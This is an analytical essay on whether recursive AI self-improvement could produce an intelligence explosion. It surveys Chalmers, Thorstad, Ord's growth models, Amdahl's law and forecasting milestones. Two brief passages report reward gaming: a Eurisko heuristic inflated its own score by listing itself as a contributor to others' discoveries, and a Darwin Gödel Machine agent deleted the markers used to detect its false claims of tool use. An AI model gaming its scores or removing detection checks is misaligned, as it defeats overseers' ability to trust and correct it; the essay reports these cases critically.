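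Editing is more promising, because engineers could test changes on copies of an emulation without harming the original. Chalmers mentions modifying emulated brains as one way to get from emulation to AI+. Engineers could easily change the file, but they would have trouble knowing which of the connections among 86 billion neurons to change. Progress would therefore depend on how much they understood or how many changes they could try.

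Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that the first improvements might come quickly. For example, engineers could simplify the neuron simulation so that it ran faster, or emulate several people with different talents. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts that early improvements to a new technology are often fast, but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce superintelligence. He notes that Bostrom himself expects emulation to reach diminishing returns fairly soon.

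An emulation might therefore contribute most by helping to find a different method. As a fallback, Chalmers expects that if people first create AI by a method that isn't extendible, the AI will help them find one that is. That seems likely if thousands of fast copies of good researchers are working on the problem. But then their discovery would be what triggers runaway improvement, and reaching human level would only have added more researchers to the search.

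### The third step

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning about the step from AI+ to AI++ into a proof by induction, in which each case leads to the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the amount by which AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is created by AIₙ and is more intelligent than it by at least δ. If every system creates the next, the series will eventually reach AI++.

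The argument for runaway self-improvement depends on each system being able to create a more intelligent one. Chalmers supports this step with the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people, at level h, can build a machine at level 1.1h. The machine is 10% more intelligent than people, so by the thesis it can build a machine at least 10% more intelligent than the best that people can build, which means a level of at least 1.1 × 1.1h = 1.21h. By the same reasoning, generation n reaches at least 1.1ⁿh.

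If the first step is a gain, proportionality thus turns it into a series of gains that never shrink. Without proportionality, the same first gain can lead almost anywhere:

| Gain in each successive generation | Level after 5 generations (people = 1) | After 10 | After 49 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% ... | 1.61 | 2.59 | 107 | Grows without limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% ... (10% divided by the generation's number) | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.55 | Grows without limit, but extremely slowly |
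| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% ... (half the previous gain) | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | Stops about 21% above the start |

Chalmers himself uses the halving gains in the last row as an example of how the thesis might fail. Walsh likewise says that an AI could improve itself infinitely many times and still gain only a limited amount of intelligence.

The middle row comes from Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh. He pointed out that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any number. He is right, but such slow growth gives little support to the idea of an explosion. It would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to become a hundred times as intelligent as people, or nearly two trillion years at one generation a second.

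The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit, so the induction is unsound. Chalmers replied that he had defined the series so that every increase is at least δ. This makes the induction valid but leaves open whether such a series can exist. McDermott also doubted that any method could be extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that the third step doesn't require this, because he expects more intelligent systems to keep thinking of new methods.

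Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. If a hundredfold gain is enough, that takes 49 generations at 10% each, 463 at 1%, or seven if intelligence doubles each generation. He admits that the calculation depends on the scale, and that an argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. So he asks for a scale on which the final number matches what people would ordinarily call far greater than human intelligence. It is not obvious that a hundredfold gain on any scale corresponds to the gap between a person and a mouse.

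### The argument without "intelligence"

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, so Chalmers restated the argument in terms of two capacities, G and H, instead of intelligence. G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is any capacity that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. His example of G is programming ability, and H could be some particular kind of reasoning.

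To state this exactly, let G(x) be system x's score on the capacity, and let G′(x) be the highest score of any system that x is able to create. G is self-amplifying, starting from people, if it meets two conditions:

- G′(people) > G(people)
- G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b), for any two later systems in the series where a scores higher than b

The first condition is that people can create something better than themselves at G. The second is the proportionality thesis, applied only to G. Together they produce the same growth as before. The link between G and H can be much looser, as long as any given level of H is certain to appear once G is high enough. If a hundredfold gain in H required a thousandfold gain in G, reaching it would take 73 generations at a 10% gain in G each, compared with 49 for a hundredfold gain in G.

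On this version, an explosion could be real but disappointing, because programming ability might grow enormously without making the machines any better at medicine or at keeping the peace. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, and he accepts that abilities that go together in people might not go together in machines. His partial solution is that systems with the amplified ability don't need the others themselves if they can create systems that have them. A brilliant programmer who knows no medicine might still write a program that diagnoses illness. Chalmers extends this to happiness, since a system that designs well might be able to create happy systems even if its skill doesn't make it happy.

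The restatement also changes the relevant threshold from all-round human-level intelligence to the current designers' level of G. People come into the first condition only because they are the first designers in the series, and the condition compares a machine with them only on G. If G is programming ability, a machine could start the series even if it remembered nothing from last week. A machine that equalled the average person in every respect might be unable to start it, since the average person can't program.

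Even on G, a machine matching people is not a special threshold. If both conditions hold, people could already create a system better than themselves, so they met the requirement before any machine equalled them. A machine that equals them adds to the workforce, perhaps hugely, but the series was already possible without it. Chalmers also notes that in principle the series could start from a system far below human level, as long as it could improve itself or design something better.

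### Thorstad's objections

Chalmers gives little evidence for proportionality. He thinks a 10% increase in abilities related to intelligence would probably lead to many breakthroughs, and so to a next generation more than 10% better. As an example, he writes that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed "nothing of importance".

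Thorstad objects that a single case shows only how much a gain in ability was worth at one moment in history, while the thesis is about a long series of gains. The table above illustrates the problem, because its three rows all begin with the same 10% and nobody who saw only the first generation could tell which row they were in. Thorstad adds that Turing's moment was particularly favourable, because computing was new and researchers had not yet used up the easy discoveries. He grants that proportionality may have held then, but he has broader doubts about whether rapid growth in any field can last.

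He also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with skill at design. The example goes from a difference in design ability to a difference in the systems people designed, but the thesis is about intelligence. Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing and much worse at designing intelligent systems. He names none of them, but a great historian or novelist may be as intelligent as anyone alive and have no idea how to build a computer. If so, a machine could become more intelligent without becoming a better designer, and the series would stop.

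Chalmers anticipated this in 2010, when he listed a poor correlation between intelligence and design ability as one way his thesis might fail. The version with G is meant to avoid the problem by making design ability the thing that grows. But Thorstad argues that the Turing example doesn't support that version either. To do so, it would have to show that a small difference in the designers' design ability led to a large difference in the design ability of what they built. It isn't obvious that Turing's computers could design anything. It also isn't obvious that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, since his achievements suggest that he was enormously better.

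Both objections succeed against the example. The first half of Thorstad's reply to the restated version is now out of date, because language models program very well, so people now build systems with some ability to design. That makes programming ability a more realistic candidate for G than it was in 2010, but it doesn't show that the second condition holds. Showing that would require a record of several generations in which each system designed the next and the gains did not shrink.

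### What the 2012 reply adds

Chalmers wrote his reply before Thorstad's paper, in response to 26 commentaries on his original article. He called it "a mild disappointment" that none concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it. He had no conclusive defence of the thesis and said that evaluating it would take careful thought about the structure of the space of possible minds.

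Chalmers does offer a point, mainly from the original article, about how designers search that space. A designer who makes only small improvements may get stuck, like a climber on a low hill who can't go any higher without first going down. Chalmers expects this to be less of a problem in a space with very many dimensions, where there are many routes upwards. Designers can also see a promising region some distance away and leap to it. This is a reasonable answer to the view that progress will stop just above human level, but it doesn't answer the charge that his evidence is local, because designers might always find another improvement but a smaller one each time.

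He also falls back on a weaker conclusion. He had argued in 2010 that even if the gains in intelligence diminish, a limited gain together with a large increase in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. That may well be true, and it doesn't require proportionality. But it concerns how much fast machines could get done, and doesn't include the endless series of better designers that the induction was meant to establish.

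In the reply, Chalmers recounts a parody he heard from a teacher in the audience at Berkeley. Suppose we train a superteacher, who is better at every kind of teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The wording follows Good's almost exactly, yet teachers have been training teachers for thousands of years without a teaching explosion.

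Chalmers suggests two ways the parody might fail. We may have no extendible method of producing a superteacher, and proportionality may fail, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The capacity of the human brain would also limit what even the best teacher could achieve. He adds that defenders of the original argument can say designing AI is different in these respects. The most obvious difference is that teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have, while AI designers can build a larger or better one. This removes one reason to expect diminishing returns, but each better brain may still be harder to design than the last.

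## Which abilities would start the loop

If runaway improvement depends on a capacity like Chalmers's G, the obvious candidate is skill at AI research.

### A machine that could work in an AI laboratory

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) give only one absolute prerequisite for an explosion: an AI must be intelligent enough to understand its own design. Some people can understand AI design, but perhaps not everyone can, so a machine fit only for general household jobs might not know how to improve an AI. If that were the best machine available, Loosemore and Goertzel would expect "growth as usual", because progress would still depend on how deeply and how fast people can think. They think the explosion starts when a machine well qualified for AGI research begins working in a research laboratory.

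The factotum matches the average person but can't start Chalmers's series. Yet Loosemore and Goertzel still call their qualified machine "human-level", and they expect it to compete with the best that human intellect can achieve. Their argument doesn't need a machine with such broad abilities, because one that could design better learning algorithms but couldn't do household chores would start the same process.

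Their prerequisite may also be too strict, since researchers improve large language models every year without fully understanding them, and a machine could do the same. But a single new employee rarely transforms a laboratory, and if Hall is right that innovation takes a community, the machine would have to replace a whole research staff, though copying the machine would make that easier.

### Skill at a task and skill at improving it

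Walsh considers his "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest against a singularity. He thinks believers confuse the intelligence needed to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. An AI might use machine learning to get better at understanding texts or proving mathematical identities, but this doesn't enable it to improve the learning algorithm itself. People, too, find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general. Raw IQ scores have risen only slowly over the past century, and raising your own IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a hundred years ago.

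This is a strong reply to anyone who expects general competence to turn into self-improvement automatically, but a weaker one to Loosemore and Goertzel, because AI research is the one task where competence and self-improvement overlap. A system that gets better at AI research gets better at designing learning algorithms, which a speech recogniser can't do.

The comparison with people is also misleading, because a loop of AIs building AIs only requires them to improve other systems, which people have done much faster than they have improved themselves. We struggle to raise our own IQ because we can't rewire our brains, but in the century when IQ rose so slowly, we went from having no electronic computers to building language models.

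Walsh's distinction does apply again one level up, to systems that improve AI. A system could be excellent at making image classifiers more accurate but bad at building a better AI researcher. Several attempts at self-improvement have run into this problem.

### Loops that began below human level

Evolution is the most successful of several processes and programs that bear on Chalmers's concession that the series could start far below human level. It went from bacteria to people in about four billion years without human intervention. The process itself also improved. For instance, sexual reproduction lets useful changes from different parents combine in one descendant. But the organisms didn't design their successors, so evolution doesn't show that a mind less intelligent than ours could do the same thing quickly.

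In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much more deliberate process, the Gödel machine, which is a program that searches for proofs about its own code. When it proves that a rewrite would earn more reward than continuing to search, it makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, and it could begin with very modest abilities. People supply the goal, the starting program and the axioms that describe the machine and its surroundings.

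Gödel machines have remained mostly theoretical, so there is no measured gain to report. Useful improvements to AI rarely come with proofs. For example, engineers usually can't prove that a new neural network will learn better than the old one, so they build and test it.

#### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's program AM, which he described in 1976, expanded its own stock of mathematical concepts from about 115 to a few hundred. It started with simple concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for inventing new concepts and judging which were interesting. From these it arrived at counting numbers, multiplication and prime numbers, and it conjectured that every whole number above one has a unique set of prime factors. Many of its other new concepts were worthless. Critics later questioned how much of the mathematics came from Lenat, who interpreted the program's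 output.

Lenat gave AM a fixed set of heuristics. They suited sets but became less and less useful as AM moved into number theory, and AM could not invent better ones. So although AM got better at mathematics for a while, its ability to make discoveries did not improve.

Eurisko, his next program, could change its heuristics too. Its best-known success was in a war game called *Traveller*, in which players design fleets of spaceships within a budget. Fleets that Lenat and Eurisko designed together won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%.

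Eurisko also stopped making progress, and Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why in 1984. AM had represented mathematical concepts as very short programs in the language Lisp, and a small random change to such a program often gives another meaningful piece of mathematics. Heuristics were much longer programs, so a small change usually produced nonsense. Lenat had to devise a new way of writing heuristics before Eurisko could usefully modify them. The program could search the space he gave it, but he had to provide a better one when that space was exhausted.

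Eurisko's scoring was another weakness. One heuristic reached the highest possible value by adding its name to the list of contributors to other valuable discoveries. A loop that improves whatever scores highly will also improve ways of gaming the score.

#### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models greatly reduced the problem with random changes, because the changes they suggest to a program usually make sense. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, has Gemini models propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for repeated use of a famous 1969 method. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and it made a key calculation in Gemini's training 23%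 faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

The last result completes a loop because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, but with a 1% saving the loop is very weak. People chose the problems, wrote the scoring programs and designed the search, and AlphaEvolve's own procedure stayed the same.

In the same year, a team from the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are language models with tools and instructions for editing software. An agent from the archive rewrites its own code, the system tests the new version on programming problems, and working versions join the archive. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

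These are large gains, and they started from an agent that failed four-fifths of the SWE-bench tasks and wasn't close to a good human programmer. When the original agent made all the changes, progress tapered off sooner, which suggests that the later agents had also become better at modifying agents. But the team kept the language model, the tests and the rules for choosing which agent to modify next the same throughout. Eurisko's problem with scoring also reappeared. When the team tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, one version deleted the markers used to detect these claims.

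These cases support Chalmers's concession that machines can begin improving themselves well below human level. But none of the programs kept improving for long, and in each one the improvement depended heavily on parts that people had chosen and the program couldn't replace.

### Better agents and better improvers

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, sort self-improving systems by two questions, which are what changes and where the feedback comes from. The thing that changes may be:

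- a single output, such as an answer or a program
- the language model
- the harness, meaning the tools, memory and instructions around the model
- the environment in which the system practises
- the improver, which proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep

The feedback may come from people, the results of a task, other AI models, or a judging method that changes with experience. Where the feedback comes from does not determine what the system improves. For example, a system can judge its own work without human help but use those judgments only to revise a single essay.

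Under this scheme, AlphaEvolve changes only outputs. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes the harness and part of the improver, since its agents make the modifications, but its rules for search and acceptance stay fixed. Liu and colleagues use the term "recursive self-improvement" only for systems that change the improver and then use the changed version to produce later improvements. This definition is narrower than the usual one, but what it describes is the right thing to measure.

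They repeatedly warn that a stronger agent is not necessarily better at improving AI systems. An agent's current score can even be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. A fair test would give the original and revised improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then compare how much each improves it.

Two recent experiments come close to this, with different results. MetaRSI-v1 updates its own methods for changing data, models and harnesses. In the second round, the updated improver gained 7.2 points and the original gained 4.9. Over five rounds, they gained 26.2 and 20.7 points in total, although the gains got smaller in both cases. The budgets in this comparison don't include the resources used to update the improver. AIDE² rewrites AI research agents, and its developers tried using an agent it had produced as the improver in place of the original. After three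 runs of 50 steps each, the two improvers had reached about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to tell apart.

There is some evidence from one setting that an AI can become better at making improvements, and a null result from another. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) suggests a helpful criterion for further evidence, which makes no reference to human-level intelligence. A system shows "recursive gain" if it helps produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue down a line of successors.

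### Crossover

All of these programs relied on people for part of the work. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from others' work on it. The definition depends on who does the work, so a system could reach crossover while it was still worse than people at many things. A very capable system might not reach it if its owners used it for medicine and left its development to human engineers.

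Crossover need not be dramatic. Suppose people make 100 units of progress a year on a system, and the system adds 25. Crossover comes when the system adds more than 100. If the people keep working as before, total yearly progress at that point is only twice what they would make alone.

Anthropic's safety policy has a rather similar threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses it when AI progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, judging by METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). People can investigate whether Cotra is right without deciding whether Anthropic's models are human-level.

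The simple addition above assumes that people and machines make progress separately, but in a real laboratory they usually do different parts of the same project. If an AI writes all the code and a person chooses all the experiments, neither could finish without the other. It is therefore more useful to measure how much the AI speeds up the project than to ask which of them is mainly responsible for the result.

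### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose a research project takes people one year. Machines take over a share f of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and do it s times as fast. The remaining share, 1 − f, takes as long as before. The whole project now takes (1 − f) + f/s years, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With s = 20, automating 80% of the work leaves 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24 years, a speed-up of about 4.2. Automating 99% leaves 0.01 + 0.0495 = 0.0595 years, a speed-up of about 17. These calculations use Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people who work with AI agents, where the speed-up is limited by the parts of a job that are new and so need human judgement.

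| Share of the work automated | Speed-up if s = 20 | Speed-up if s = 1,000 | Limit however fast the machines are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 17 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 20 | 1,000 | None |

When half the work still needs people, making the machines faster adds little. Going from 20 times human speed to 1,000 times raises the overall speed-up only from 1.9 to 2.0. Near the bottom of the table, where almost all the work is automated, small differences in coverage have a large effect. With machines working at 1,000 times human speed, automating the final 1% multiplies the overall speed-up by eleven.

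AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini shows how strict the limit can be. It made one calculation 23% faster, but this saved only 1% of training time. The calculation must have taken up only about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help with some parts of building a model much more than others. They think this is likely to cause "growth spurts" that stall when the parts AI helps less become the bottleneck.

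Under the formula, matching people still matters somewhat, because as long as one essential step of AI research needs a person, the whole project has to wait. A machine that merely equals people at that step removes the wait, because it can do the step at machine speed. But the formula concerns matching people at each task of AI research, and it doesn't include household skills. The speed-up rises smoothly, with no sudden jump at any particular level, and gets steeper as the last tasks that need people are automated.

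An AI that matched people at every task would still face some delays. If a tenth of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, the project can't run more than ten times faster, even with perfect researchers.

In other ways the formula is too pessimistic, because it assumes that the project stays the same. A laboratory with cheap machine labour could reorganise, for example by running a thousand mediocre experiments where it used to pay an expert to choose the best ten. Quantity would then replace some human judgement, at least where experiments are cheap.

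The share of automated work can also keep rising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates how efficiently AI does the tasks it can do from the share of tasks it can do at all, and assumes that this share never quite reaches 100%. That assumption doesn't by itself rule out an explosion. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of work that needs people halves with each generation of AI, from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%. The limit on the speed-up then doubles each time, from 5 times to 10, 20 and 40 times, even though some work always needs people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence, which it describes as indirect, and similarly concludes that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

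### How broad an AI researcher has to be

Skill at AI research and general ability may be hard to separate in practice. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most of a researcher's work requires more than pure reasoning. Researchers must also act independently, handle images as well as text, and keep track of long projects. On this view, by the time AI can do the whole job, it will also be able to do most other jobs in the economy.

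This is plausible for the whole job, but the loop could start before machines can do all of it. A laboratory that automates 80% of its research with fast machines already works four or five times as quickly, even if the machines are hopeless at the remaining 20%. Cunningham and colleagues similarly divide AI's abilities into "narrow" ones, which help to improve algorithms, and "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration includes only the narrow ones.

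They admit that this clean division is a strong simplification. In reality, the narrow group would probably include much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and progress there could spill over into other work. The loop can probably start with fairly narrow abilities but may need much broader ones to reach full speed.

### Milestones that replace "human-level AI"

Forecasters who care about this loop now tend to name a job and ask what an employer would choose. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses several milestones of this kind:

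- An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts it.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

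The first two concern AI research, and only the third resembles the older idea of all-round ability. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson use a milestone close to SAR, AI that fully automates AI research, and ask whether progress would then accelerate.

These definitions take account of Amdahl's law. The forum discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* argues that an AI can't outdo all human researchers unless it can also do whichever task would otherwise hold up the rest. This is nearly right, though a company might accept AIs that were slightly worse than the best person at one step if they were vastly faster at everything else. The AIs would still have to do that step, because no people would be left to do it.

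The milestones are also easier to connect with evidence. The group used to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive from time horizons, the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. But nobody knew what length would be enough to replace a company's engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they preferred uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. They estimate how long the gain above 1 takes to double (an uplift of 1.5 would become 2, then 3) and extend the trend until it reaches the level they expect of an Automated Coder.

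By 10 November, the forecast dates had moved much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect SAR to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected SAR sooner than the others did, had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at only 50%. The forecasters changed their dates mainly because of METR's assessment, from which they infer that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7.

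Their methods give a range of dates for SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line trend in research taste, or judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much research speeds up with each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
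| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Trend in researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several of the methods rely on the same few months of evidence from one company. The earliest date is also fragile. With the added condition that the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May, the full model estimates slower growth and so predicts a later arrival.

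The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November forecast puts a complete AI researcher before that date. Someone who distrusts the dates can still use the milestones, because it would be much easier to recognise that a company had decided to replace its researchers than that AI had reached "human-level" intelligence.

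## Whether the loop would run away

Even if an AI company replaced all its human researchers with AI systems that did the job at least as well, progress could speed up, hold steady or slow almost to a stop, depending on two things. One is how much each improvement helps with the next, and the other is how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom expressed this in *Superintelligence* as an equation:

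rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so optimisation power rises as the system improves. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount each year, and if it rises faster than that, progress slows down.

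The equation is close to a definition, so the disagreement is about recalcitrance. Bostrom gave reasons to think it might be low near human level. For example, a machine that could read about as well as a person could quickly absorb much of the world's written knowledge. This would make human level special for a while, at least in reading. But language models absorbed much of that text years before they were any good at research, so AI developers have probably already made most of this easy progress.

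Thorstad thinks defenders of an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. He argues that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that one slow step can hold up a process, that physical limits eventually stop any exponential trend, and that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement at tasks such as chess.

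The chip example supports both sides. Ideas got much harder to find, yet chip density kept doubling for decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers. A self-improving AI would also have a growing research staff, because each improvement would let the same computers do more research. Whether the loop would run away therefore depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the staff grows.

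### A model of research returns

The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of this in 1995 for technology in general, and several recent papers apply it to AI. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives its central equation as

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **A** is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power.
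- **Ȧ** is the rate at which A improves.
- **L** is the amount of research labour.
- **δ** is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- **λ** (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ = 0.8, doubling the number of researchers brings only 1.74 times as much progress.
- **β** (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0.6, the same staff takes 52% longer over each doubling of A than over the last.

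Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = δ × L^λ / A^β

While people do the research, the company has to keep hiring to hold the growth rate steady. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, it needs about 1.7 times as many researchers each time A doubles.

Now suppose AI does all the research. If C is the amount of computing power available, the amount of labour is L = C × A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the equation gives

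Ȧ/A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If C stays fixed, the growth rate rises with A only when λ is greater than β. In the example, each doubling of A supplies twice as many researchers. Keeping the growth rate steady would take only 1.7 times as many, so growth speeds up and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If β is 1.0, keeping the growth rate steady would take about 2.4 times as many researchers, so growth slows and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

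These differences add up. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.6 | λ = 0.8, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 3.5 years |
| All ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 5.8 years | 20 years |
| The same gain with a fixed human staff | 122 years | 1,023 years |
| Eventually | Reaches infinity after 7.7 years | Keeps growing, ever more slowly |

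A loop that slows down can still be extremely powerful. In the right-hand column, the loop never runs away, but it makes as much progress in 20 years as a fixed human staff would make in a thousand years.

Human level matters in this model only as the point at which AI labour replaces human labour and L starts to grow with A. It does not determine λ or β, so if λ is less than β, growth will slow down even after machines as good as the world's best researchers take over the research.

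The exponents might change when machines take over the research, since existing estimates come from research done by humans. A lack of variety among copies of one AI would lower λ, while instant sharing of results would raise it. But both effects would depend on how the machines work and how the company organises them, and there is no reason to expect λ to rise above β just as machines reach human level.

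Ord also points out that this is a model of a "labour explosion", because a rise in A means more AI researchers, not smarter ones. A company would presumably also use some of them to design more intelligent systems, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound.

### Generation time

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity in the table to happen. A model can describe a process well for years and then break down. He argues that the infinity comes partly from treating progress as continuous, as though every improvement instantly made the researchers more productive. In reality, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time.

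The best-known example of a shrinking generation time comes from a 1985 paper by Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over improving them. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years, by which time the computers would be infinitely fast.

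If every generation takes the same amount of time, capability can't reach a vertical asymptote, a date by which it would pass every finite level. Suppose each generation takes six months and the gains keep growing, so that capability first doubles, then rises fourfold, then eightfold, then sixteenfold. After two years it is 1,024 times its starting level, and after five years about 36 million billion times. Growth keeps accelerating, but capability stays finite at every date because only a finite number of generations fit into any period and each brings a finite gain.

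Ord proves that an asymptote requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up without limit. Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, ... years shrink fast enough, but 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, ... do not, because their total has no limit. The size of the gains in each round therefore matters surprisingly little. Yampolskiy's gains shrink, but they add up without limit, so their total could still reach infinity in finite time if the rounds got short quickly enough.

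No real process could keep this up. If a two-year cycle halved in length each time, the hundredth would last about 10⁻²² seconds, roughly the time light takes to cross a couple of large atomic nuclei. Even Kurzweil, who did more than most to popularise the technological singularity, thought infinite growth unlikely because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum well before that. It takes decades to design a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, and months to design a better way to train a large model. An AI agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but instructions are only a small part of what makes a good researcher, so this loop would soon run out of improvements.

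He therefore thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly have several phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate climbs.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Capability approaches some limit and levels off.

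Suppose capability doubles every generation and the generation time falls from a year to a month. Growth would speed up from a factor of 2 each year to a factor of 4,096 each year, and then stop speeding up. This would be an intelligence explosion by any ordinary standard, even without a vertical asymptote. The last phase could begin at almost any level, because the limit might be the best possible reasoning or something much lower, such as the best that today's kind of neural network can do with the available data.

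*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly separates three quantities: how much improvements in AI help research, how quickly further gains get harder, and how long an improvement takes to increase research ability. Human-level intelligence isn't one of them, though any of the three could change as machines take over tasks from people.

### What the choice of scale can hide

Whether AI progress appears to be speeding up also depends on how people measure it. Chess programs have gained Elo rating points at a fairly steady rate, so their progress looks linear. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially if measured by those odds. This weakens Thorstad's point about chess, because the "only linear" improvement partly reflects the choice of scale.

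Ord shows that some conclusions don't depend on the scale used. If a quantity reaches infinity by a certain date, its logarithm does too, so switching between the two scales doesn't change whether there is a vertical asymptote. It can change whether growth is faster than exponential.

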